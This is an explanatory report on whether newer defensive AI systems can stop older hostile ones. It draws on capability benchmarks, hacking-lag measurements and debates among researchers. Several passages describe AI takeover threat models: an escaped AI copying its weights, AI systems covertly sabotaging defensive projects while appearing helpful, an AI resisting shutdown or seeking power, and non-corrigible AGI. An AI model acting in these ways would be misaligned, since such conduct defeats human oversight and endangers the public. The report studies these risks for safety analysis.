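# Can newer defensive AI systems beat older hostile ones?

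## Hostile and defensive AI systems: the background

A hostile AI is a system that acts against the people defending against it, whether it pursues its own aims or its operator's. A defensive AI is a system that people use to prevent, find, stop or repair the harm a hostile one does. Developers now replace their best AI systems within months, so a system that turns hostile may soon face a better one working for its intended victims. Some people expect this turnover to keep hostile systems in check, while others doubt that the better system will arrive in time or be used for defense.

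### Models, weights and agents

Developers update an AI system by replacing its model, a large neural network that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers make a model. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, often by rewarding good answers. Both stages adjust the weights, a very long list of numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside the network. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, but copying its weights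 costs next to nothing.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can filter those requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Developers have no such control over a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most of the hostile behaviour that worries people needs an agent, because breaking into a company takes many steps, each of which depends on the results of the last.

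Newer AI models replace older ones quickly. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026, at first for selected customers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 75 days later, on 17 November. Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at under a third of the cost. OpenAI called off a model in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short in internal tests on staying within its authorised scope. Defenders who rely on the next model therefore also depend on it being fit to release.

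Older models stay in use after their successors appear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and will not retire it before November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The newest model on sale is also not always the best in existence. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and developers never release some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

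### What makes one model more capable than another

The usual evidence of a model's capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On Artificial Analysis's general index in November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). On Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work mentioned above, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in OpenAI's own figures, which exclude nine tasks on which the Fable run had switched to a substitute model. Which model is more capable therefore depends partly on the test, and neither of these tests pits a model against an opponent.

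GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as September's Astra, but cost $1.01 a task compared with Astra's $6.24. An attacker or defender on a fixed budget could attempt about six times as many tasks with Sol.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something easier to picture, which is how long a task a model can finish. It times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, many of them in machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve through the results:

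$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ crosses one half, $t_{50} = e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is always shorter, at $t_{80} = t_{50} \cdot 4^{-1/b}$. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can run unattended. METR also treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks.

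Two successive Anthropic models show why both horizons are useful. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it lists about 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon became almost two and a half times as long, but the 80% horizon only about 1.4 times as long. These estimates are loose, and METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again after a failure, but it probably isn't for a defender whose failed automatic repairs break the system.

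There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed them for 26 AIs and 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that, from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks its AI finished 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

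METR's own work partly supports him. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress may well be faster in work where success is easy to check, such as getting an attack to run, than in work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether odd network traffic comes from an intruder.

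### Three ways an AI can be hostile

An AI might pursue aims of its own and escape its developer. It would have to copy its weights out or recreate them, then find machines that can run them. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, though this is becoming less of a barrier. Frontier agents have already attempted such copying in controlled evaluations, but current systems may lack any lasting motive for it. Outside the laboratory, the event that most resembles an escape is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an AI could copy itself reliably, switching off a server would no longer stop it, and the copies that hid best would outlast the rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses this danger at length.

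Defensive systems would counter an escaped AI by watching for attempts to copy weights, hunting for copies on rented or hijacked machines, and closing the flaws through which the copies spread. Threats are unlikely to help. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can notice a threat, weigh the consequences and change course, and that an uncontrolled AI may not have the incentives to do so. It recommends dedicated response teams that prepare before any AI escapes. It also warns that developers currently train models on the practices that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour.

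The hostile party may instead be human. Criminals or a state agency can use a stolen model, or an open-weight one they downloaded, for their own aims. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. People might also deliberately release a self-copying agent as a kind of worm and then lose control of it, after which it would differ little from an escaped one. While people still operate the system, though, police can arrest them.

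In this report, a defensive AI mostly does the work of a company's security staff. It looks for flaws before attackers find them, screens messages and logins, and cleans up after a break-in. One example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers. In testing, it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

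Finally, a rival state can train and deploy its own model for spying, sabotage or war. Such a state has chips and engineers and can replace its model as readily as anyone else, so there is less reason to expect its AI to be the older one. Intelligence and military staff would use defensive AI to search government networks for intruders and harden power grids. Retaliation is at least possible, because there is a government to retaliate against.

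### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and zero-days

Much of the contest between these systems is over flaws in software. Suppose a clinic puts patients' letters on its website, and the address of one letter ends in 1041. A patient types 1042 instead and sees somebody else's letter, because the website never checks who is asking. The missing check is a vulnerability. A short program that goes through all the numbers and saves every letter is an exploit. The company that wrote the clinic's software can send out an update that corrects the mistake, called a patch, which the clinic then has to install.

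The flaw is a zero-day if attackers are already using it when it becomes public, before the clinic has a patch, though definitions vary. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, requires only that the flaw was previously unknown. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* distinguishes flaws that become public before the vendor knows about them from flaws that become public before a fix exists. Once a zero-day is public, it becomes an "n-day" or "one-day" vulnerability, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*. An n-day still works against any clinic that has not installed the patch.

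A defensive AI could help at each stage by spotting the missing check, writing the patch or noticing that one visitor has requested nine thousand letters in a row. But it cannot erase the thief's copies. This is irreversible harm, meaning harm that a stronger defender cannot undo later.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI in general favours attackers or defenders is a separate question from whether a later AI beats an earlier one, though people often answer one with evidence about the other. The first question concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker, relative to what the attacker spends.

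A toy formula keeps them apart. Let $d$ be the capability of the defender's AI and $a$ the capability of the attacker's. Let $k$ be the head start that an attacker enjoys when the two are equal, which is negative if defenders have the natural advantage. The defender holds if

$$d - a > k.$$

AI favours attackers if $k$ is positive, but a newer defensive AI can still beat an older hostile one if a few months of progress make $d - a$ larger than $k$. For example, if $k$ is 10 and the defender's newer model is 15 points better, the defender wins. The defender can also lose when AI favours defence, as happens if $k$ is −5 and the attacker's model is 15 points better. Real capability does not sit on a single scale like this, and the formula also leaves out time, which is a serious omission.

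Finding the 81 flaws was good for Firefox, but it settles neither question. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found the same flaws, and the model was not competing against an older hostile AI.

### System A and System B

In a hypothetical timeline, a developer releases System A in January. System A turns hostile in March, in any of the ways described above. Defenders get System B, a more capable model, in July.

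How much better B is than A depends on how fast models are improving. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original chart, the length of task that models can finish doubled every four months. Bengio and colleagues, writing earlier, give a doubling time of about seven months. If A has a 50% chance of finishing a four-hour task, six months of progress would give B the same chance on a task of about eleven hours on the faster trend ($4 \times 2^{6/4}$) or about seven hours on the slower one ($4 \times 2^{6/7}$). That is a real advantage, though nobody can yet say how large an attacker's head start it would offset.

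B plays no part from March to July. The defenders have models of A's generation, very likely including copies of A, so the two sides are roughly equal and the outcome depends mostly on the offence-defence balance. An escaped A could spend these four months copying its weights to unmonitored machines. Criminals could use A to find zero-days in widely used software, steal passwords and install backdoors in networks. A rival state might do the same things more quietly and save the access for later.

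In July, B starts work on whatever A has left behind. It can find the flaws A was using, write patches and search for intruders. A's prospects then depend on whether it changes. A frozen system does not improve after it gets loose, so its lag, meaning how many months it trails the defenders' best AI, keeps growing. If A is frozen, its lag is six months in July and reaches a year by the following January if the defenders keep upgrading. A trailing system, or its operator, keeps moving to newer models, so its lag stays roughly constant.

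After July, even a frozen A can still use passwords that nobody has changed and known vulnerabilities that nobody has patched, and it can remain on machines that no one has asked B to inspect. B cannot take back the letters that A copied from the clinic in April, or restore anything A deleted that had no backup.

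## The argument that a newer AI will beat an older hostile one

Two prominent people defend the hope that System B will deal with System A, but they mean different things by it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in January 2024 that good AI systems would defeat bad ones by being smarter. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filters and bug-finding software, so that people stay safe even if the smartest AI is hostile.

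### LeCun: smarter AI will police bad AI

When LeCun defended Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights, TIME asked why he was sure that this wouldn't give attackers an advantage. He said developers could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad actors never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. He preferred openness, and said that then "it's my good AI against your bad AI."

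The interviewer then asked what would happen if someone built an urge to dominate into an AI. LeCun replied that "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with human offenders. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun pointed to the United States, where the police have a legal monopoly on force but many people own very powerful weapons. This is a weak answer, because he went on to call those weapons a bigger danger to North Americans than AI, so the police evidently haven't removed the danger.

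LeCun has other reasons for optimism. He thinks hostile AIs will be rare, because intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and developers have no reason to add one. He also thinks progress will be gradual, so nobody will switch on a giant computer and see it take over the world a minute later. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he shares his host's view that people are fundamentally good, which makes wide access to AI seem likely to strengthen good people more than bad ones.

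These short interview answers don't explain why criminals would lag behind. A criminal can download an open-weight model on the same day as a hospital, so openness alone doesn't create the lag. Perhaps well-meaning users are more numerous and better funded, and build on each release faster. That is plausible, but LeCun offered no evidence for it. He did cite a RAND Corporation study which found that the AI systems of the time made it no easier to plan a bioweapon, but he conceded that future systems were a different matter. He doesn't seem to have become more worried since. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, introduces a transcript of LeCun's keynote at that year's UN Open Source Week with the summary that fears around AI are overblown.

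### Buterin: protect people whoever has the best AI

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones. "Decentralized" means that no single authority runs the defences, since that authority could become the danger. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". LeCun's argument depends on something close to that assumption, because it requires the good AIs to be smarter than the bad ones.

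In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the idea to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a superhuman AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the attacker gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.

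His arithmetic for airborne disease shows what he has in mind. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that tests which tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it by 3, and that a modest boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it by 1.5. Together these give

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

Epidemiologists usually say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Measures that together cut transmission 18-fold would bring that number to 1 or below, and the outbreak would stop growing. The reductions from each measure multiply only if the measures work independently, and they may not. For example, someone who stays home after a positive test gains nothing from the filters at the office. Still, filters can reduce infections even if whoever designed the virus is smarter than the defenders.

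Buterin reasons similarly about software. He thinks an attacker would do a lot of damage while only they had a superintelligent bug-finder. Once developers have such tools too, he expects them to check every change and remove the flaws before releasing the code. He makes exceptions for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want, and for programs where nobody cares enough about security. He admits he is more optimistic than many very smart people in cybersecurity.

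To counter a super-persuasive AI, he would give each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device. It could help its owner spot manipulation even if it were slightly less intelligent than the persuader. His defenders can therefore have the weaker AI, the opposite of LeCun's scenario.

In the toy inequality $d - a > k$, LeCun relies on a large lead in capability, $d - a$, while Buterin wants to push the attacker's head start, $k$, far below zero. If $k$ is −10, a defender whose AI is 5 points worse than the attacker's still holds off the attack, but one whose AI is 15 points worse doesn't. Buterin accepts this limit, and says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

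He also lists three preconditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He calls his arguments speculative.

### The four premises

The argument that a newer AI will beat an older hostile one is closer to LeCun's position than to Buterin's. It has four premises:

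1. The hostile system falls behind the frontier (the lag premise).
2. The newest systems work for the defenders, who can use them (the allegiance premise).
3. The more capable side wins the contest (the contest premise).
4. The win comes before irreversible harm (the timing premise).

The conclusion is that the newer AI stops the hostile one before it does irreversible harm. The argument fails if any one of its four premises is removed, as Systems A and B show.

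If the lag premise fails, the criminals running A switch to B in July, and both sides have the same model. If the allegiance premise fails, A is still the weaker model, but the hospitals it attacks can't afford B, don't trust it with their networks, or find that B is hostile too. If the contest premise fails, the hospitals may use B well and still lose, because B has to guard ten thousand entrances and A only has to get through one. If the timing premise fails, B may remove every copy of A in August, but too late to stop A from releasing a pathogen three months earlier.

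The argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. At 80% each, it is 41%. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The chance that people stay safe should be higher than the product, because A might turn out to be incompetent, the police might arrest its operator, or one of Buterin's filters might stop its virus without any help from a newer AI.

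### A strong version and a weak version

People who make this argument can mean that the newer AI always wins, or only that it shortens an attack and limits the damage. LeCun describes bad actors as always trailing behind, which fits the first meaning better.

The strong version needs every premise, though the lag can be constant instead of growing, provided it is long enough to matter. Because it claims that defenders "always" win, it also requires them to beat every hostile system. If defenders have a 99% chance of beating each hostile system, and a hundred such systems appear as independent threats, the chance of beating them all is only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$.

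The weak version can use a much looser timing premise. Suppose A steals 10,000 medical records a month from March, and B arrives in July and takes a month to remove it. A steals 50,000 records, instead of the 250,000 it would have stolen over 25 months if B had not stopped it. B can't recover the stolen records, but it prevents four-fifths of the thefts.

The argument also doesn't require the newer AI to win outright, because it is worth having even if it finds only half of the older AI's hiding places. Not every defender needs to use the newer AI, but it can't limit the older one unless some do. The lag between the two can be small, as long as the newer AI is better at some part of the work.

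The weak version is much easier to believe, but it is less comforting when most of the harm comes in a single event. A late defender can still save something from a thief who works month by month, but it may have nothing left to save after an AI releases a deadly pathogen.

### Byrnes's four reasons why good AI would fail

Before LeCun's interview, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had made perhaps the fullest case against relying on good AI. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that, in many scenarios, powerful good AGIs would fail to defend people against bad ones that had escaped control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

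One of his reasons is an imbalance between offence and defence, which contradicts the contest premise. If destroying something takes far fewer resources than protecting it, a better model may not be enough. In the toy inequality, $k$ is then larger than any lead that a few months of progress can give.

He also expects people not to trust good AGIs enough, which contradicts the allegiance premise. That premise requires both that a defensive AI be loyal and that people let it act. A loyal AI may be useless if nobody does. Suppose it tells a bank that it has found a flaw in the payment system and wants to rewrite the code that night. A careful manager would want days of checks, and would usually be right to.

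Limited resources are another obstacle on his list. They weaken the contest premise because a better model doesn't guarantee more chips, money or machines. They also weaken the allegiance premise when they keep defenders from running the newest model everywhere they need it. Defenders have to spread their resources, while an attacker can concentrate on one weak target.

His remaining reason, the need to prevent bad AGIs from arising in the first place, bears on the timing premise. If an escaped AGI could quickly do irreversible harm, a good AGI that starts work after the escape would be too late, however capable it is.

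None of these reasons contradicts the premise that the hostile AI lags behind. Byrnes's case would hold even if every hostile AI stopped improving and the defenders' models got better each month. Other critics reject the premise. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend) describes a scenario in which someone tells an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve itself there and come out when it has a strategy that works. Such an AI would no longer be the older system. This would require robots that can build and run factories without human help, which is a lot to assume about any AI that escapes soon.

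Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He disagrees with Buterin, who hopes that resilience will. The remedies he thinks might work are all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI. They could build a friendly AGI that isn't corrigible, meaning it doesn't let people correct it or switch it off, and have it fight the bad ones. Or, after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, they could build an enormous defence system against all AGIs.

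The friendly, non-corrigible AGI could respond as fast as the attacker because it wouldn't have to wait for the bank manager's approval. But nobody could stop it if its makers had got its aims slightly wrong, which is why the trust problem is so hard. Byrnes thinks these remedies are unlikely to happen, partly because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build and partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively. Small mistakes in carrying out the remedies could also be disastrous.

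### Bengio's objection about numbers

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, answers an argument similar to LeCun's in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The argument is that if everyone had their own AGI, the good AGIs would win because there are more good people than bad.

Bengio denies that a well-meaning owner guarantees a well-behaved AGI. An AGI with a harmless task may still find it useful to avoid being shut down or to gain power, so we can't infer the number of good AIs from the number of good people. This is an objection to the allegiance premise.

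He also doubts that a majority of good AIs would beat a minority of rogue ones, because a rogue AI would presumably choose a method of attack that favours the attacker. His main example is a bioweapon that the AI develops secretly and releases all at once, so that the disease spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a disease can mutate and infect the side that released it. That risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

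Bengio's example is more an objection to the timing premise than to the contest premise. The good AIs might well be better biologists than the rogue one, and might eventually find the cure. Having more of them helps only with work they can divide among themselves.

Rapid replacement could push a hostile AI to attack before newer defenders exist. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which knows it will be replaced within months may have to turn on people as soon as it has any chance of winning. It would then face AI systems of its own generation. But a system that strikes early, while it is still weak, is more likely to fail.

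### What the optimists answer

Buterin's essays contain a reply to Bengio's silent pandemic scenario. PCR, the standard laboratory test, only finds genetic sequences that are already known, but newer methods could look for unknown viruses in the environment. If enough places had sensors using these methods, a quiet outbreak would set off alarms. He adds that imperfect defences can still be useful. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. This wouldn't deter an AI that expects to be replaced next month, since it has little to lose.

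The sensors also have to be in place before the attack. Buterin says the critique he found most compelling was that strong AI may arrive in a few years, long before society has built its defences. He doesn't count on the timing premise holding by itself, and suggests two ways to gain time. One is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. The other, if liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from several international bodies, which would have to approve all the chips or none.

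Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that trustworthy AIs will lose if they are six months behind hostile ones. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than three months. The defenders would then have the older AI, contrary to the argument's premise that theirs is newer.

Whether six months is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. On the slower trend for Systems A and B, the length of task that a model can finish grew by a factor of about 1.8 in six months. If AI were improving itself so fast that this length doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of $2^6 = 64$ in the same time. Kokotajlo has something like the faster case in mind.

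Tom Davidson, replying to him in the same discussion, thinks a six-month delay is fine because both a takeover and the defences against it would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. The two disagree about how much a very capable AI can do without that infrastructure, for instance by hacking or persuasion, and there is little evidence on either side yet.

Kokotajlo also objects that there may be no loyal AI to call on. In his scenario, nobody works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the leading company's AIs secretly sabotage any defensive project that would really hold them back, while making a show of funding the rest. Davidson suggests that the company could check for this by asking its AI for the fifty best defensive projects, asking human experts for their own fifty, and treating any good idea the AI left out as evidence against it. He concedes that a company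 probably wouldn't go to the trouble.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant, worries that several hostile superintelligences would join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might betray the others for a reward, and that humans can make more credible promises than AIs that are breaking the law, because humans have courts and contracts. Finnveden thinks people probably wouldn't offer a large enough reward, even if it would save them.

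Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI optimism, asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even Covid-19 didn't end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone prompt heavy spending on advance defences. These are fair points against assuming that defences come first, though two examples don't show that they always come late.

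Kokotajlo has challenged both Buterin and Davidson to write a step-by-step scenario in which their defences work. He predicts that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the loyal AI advisers, and when. He says that nobody may be able to build them before 2028, and that by then the leading company's AI might already be working to undermine anyone who tries.

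## Whether an older hostile AI stays behind

Kokotajlo's question about who will build loyal AI advisers concerns the premise that the defensive AIs are loyal. The premise that older hostile AIs stay behind is easier to check, because several institutes now measure how fast models are improving at hacking and how far the weaker ones trail. These measurements cover cyberattacks far better than biology, persuasion or war. They are most useful for judging the threat from criminals, or from an escaped AI that spreads by breaking into computers.

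### How fast models are getting better at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures an 80% time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

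Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. To compare models from different years, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take experts 8 to 12 hours. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

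Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a somewhat slower pace using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimates that the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

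AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a more recent sign of the pace. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

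These runs are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded company, because no human security staff responded to the attacks, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The runs are better evidence of how much one generation of models differs from the next.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

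A criminal who can't get a frontier model to help with an attack will probably download an open-weight one, so the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is a reasonable estimate of the criminal's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

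Other estimates are similar. Lyptus puts open models 5.7 months behind, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave four to eight months based on outside data. The most recent estimate is slightly longer than several earlier ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scores where the closed models did six to seven months before. So the gap may have stopped shrinking.

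A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, uses a test called ExploitBench, which has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed program and its patch, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible milestones, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available milestones that the model reaches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

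| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |

GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but was much weaker. Defenders need a model closer to the frontier than the attacker's, regardless of which came out later.

The scores also overstate how much help an attacker would get from the public versions of closed models such as Opus 4.8, because CAISI turned off their developers' filters. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with its own safeguards on.

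Two weeks later, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, slightly above CAISI's earlier figure. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the US models reached the last milestone, running arbitrary code, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. A model that gets a third of the way may be useless to an attacker who needs that last step.

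The size of the lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that some early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview hid a large difference in their ability to build exploits, because both models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks used. The lag disappears on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

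### Frozen and trailing systems

Suppose that the length of task the best models can finish doubles every $T$ months. A system that is $L$ months behind then faces a rival whose task length is longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

On AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, a system that was at the frontier when it got loose and then stayed frozen for a year faces a rival with $2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$ times its task length. After two years, the factor is about 34. A trailing system that stays four to seven months behind faces a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, this year and next year. The slower estimates of the pace make the gaps smaller:

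| Doubling time | Frozen for 12 months | Trailing by 4 months | Trailing by 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | 4.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The table combines two kinds of measurement, because AISI estimated the lag by comparing success rates and the pace by fitting a trend to task lengths. A frozen open-weight model would be further behind than the first column shows, because it would already be four to seven months behind when it got loose. After a year, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, its rival could complete tasks 11 to 16 times as long as it could.

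So the assumption that an older hostile AI stays behind is well supported if the AI is frozen, but only weakly supported if it keeps improving while trailing newer systems. The disadvantage from a fixed lag in months also grows as progress speeds up. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every two months, a system six months behind would face a rival that could complete tasks 8 times as long as it could, compared with about 2.4 times at today's pace.

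A trailing system also keeps improving in absolute terms. If the frontier model can finish a hacking task that takes a human expert four hours, a model six months behind can finish one that takes about 1 hour 40 minutes. A year later, at the same pace, the two can finish tasks of about 23 hours and nearly 10 hours. The trailing system is still six months behind, but it can now do more than a full day of expert work, which makes it a greater threat to a clinic whose defences haven't changed in that year.

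Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They wrote for Anthropic, which has an interest in portraying a model from its competitor Z.ai as dangerous. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3 also did well in Epoch AI's own experiment. It built working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The team first spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, and similar attacks on Chrome failed.

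People disagree about how much this matters. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks after GLM-5.3's release that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden jump in risk. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, he mostly kept to this view but admitted he was nervous about it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that a hacker using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

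### Why task length is not fighting strength

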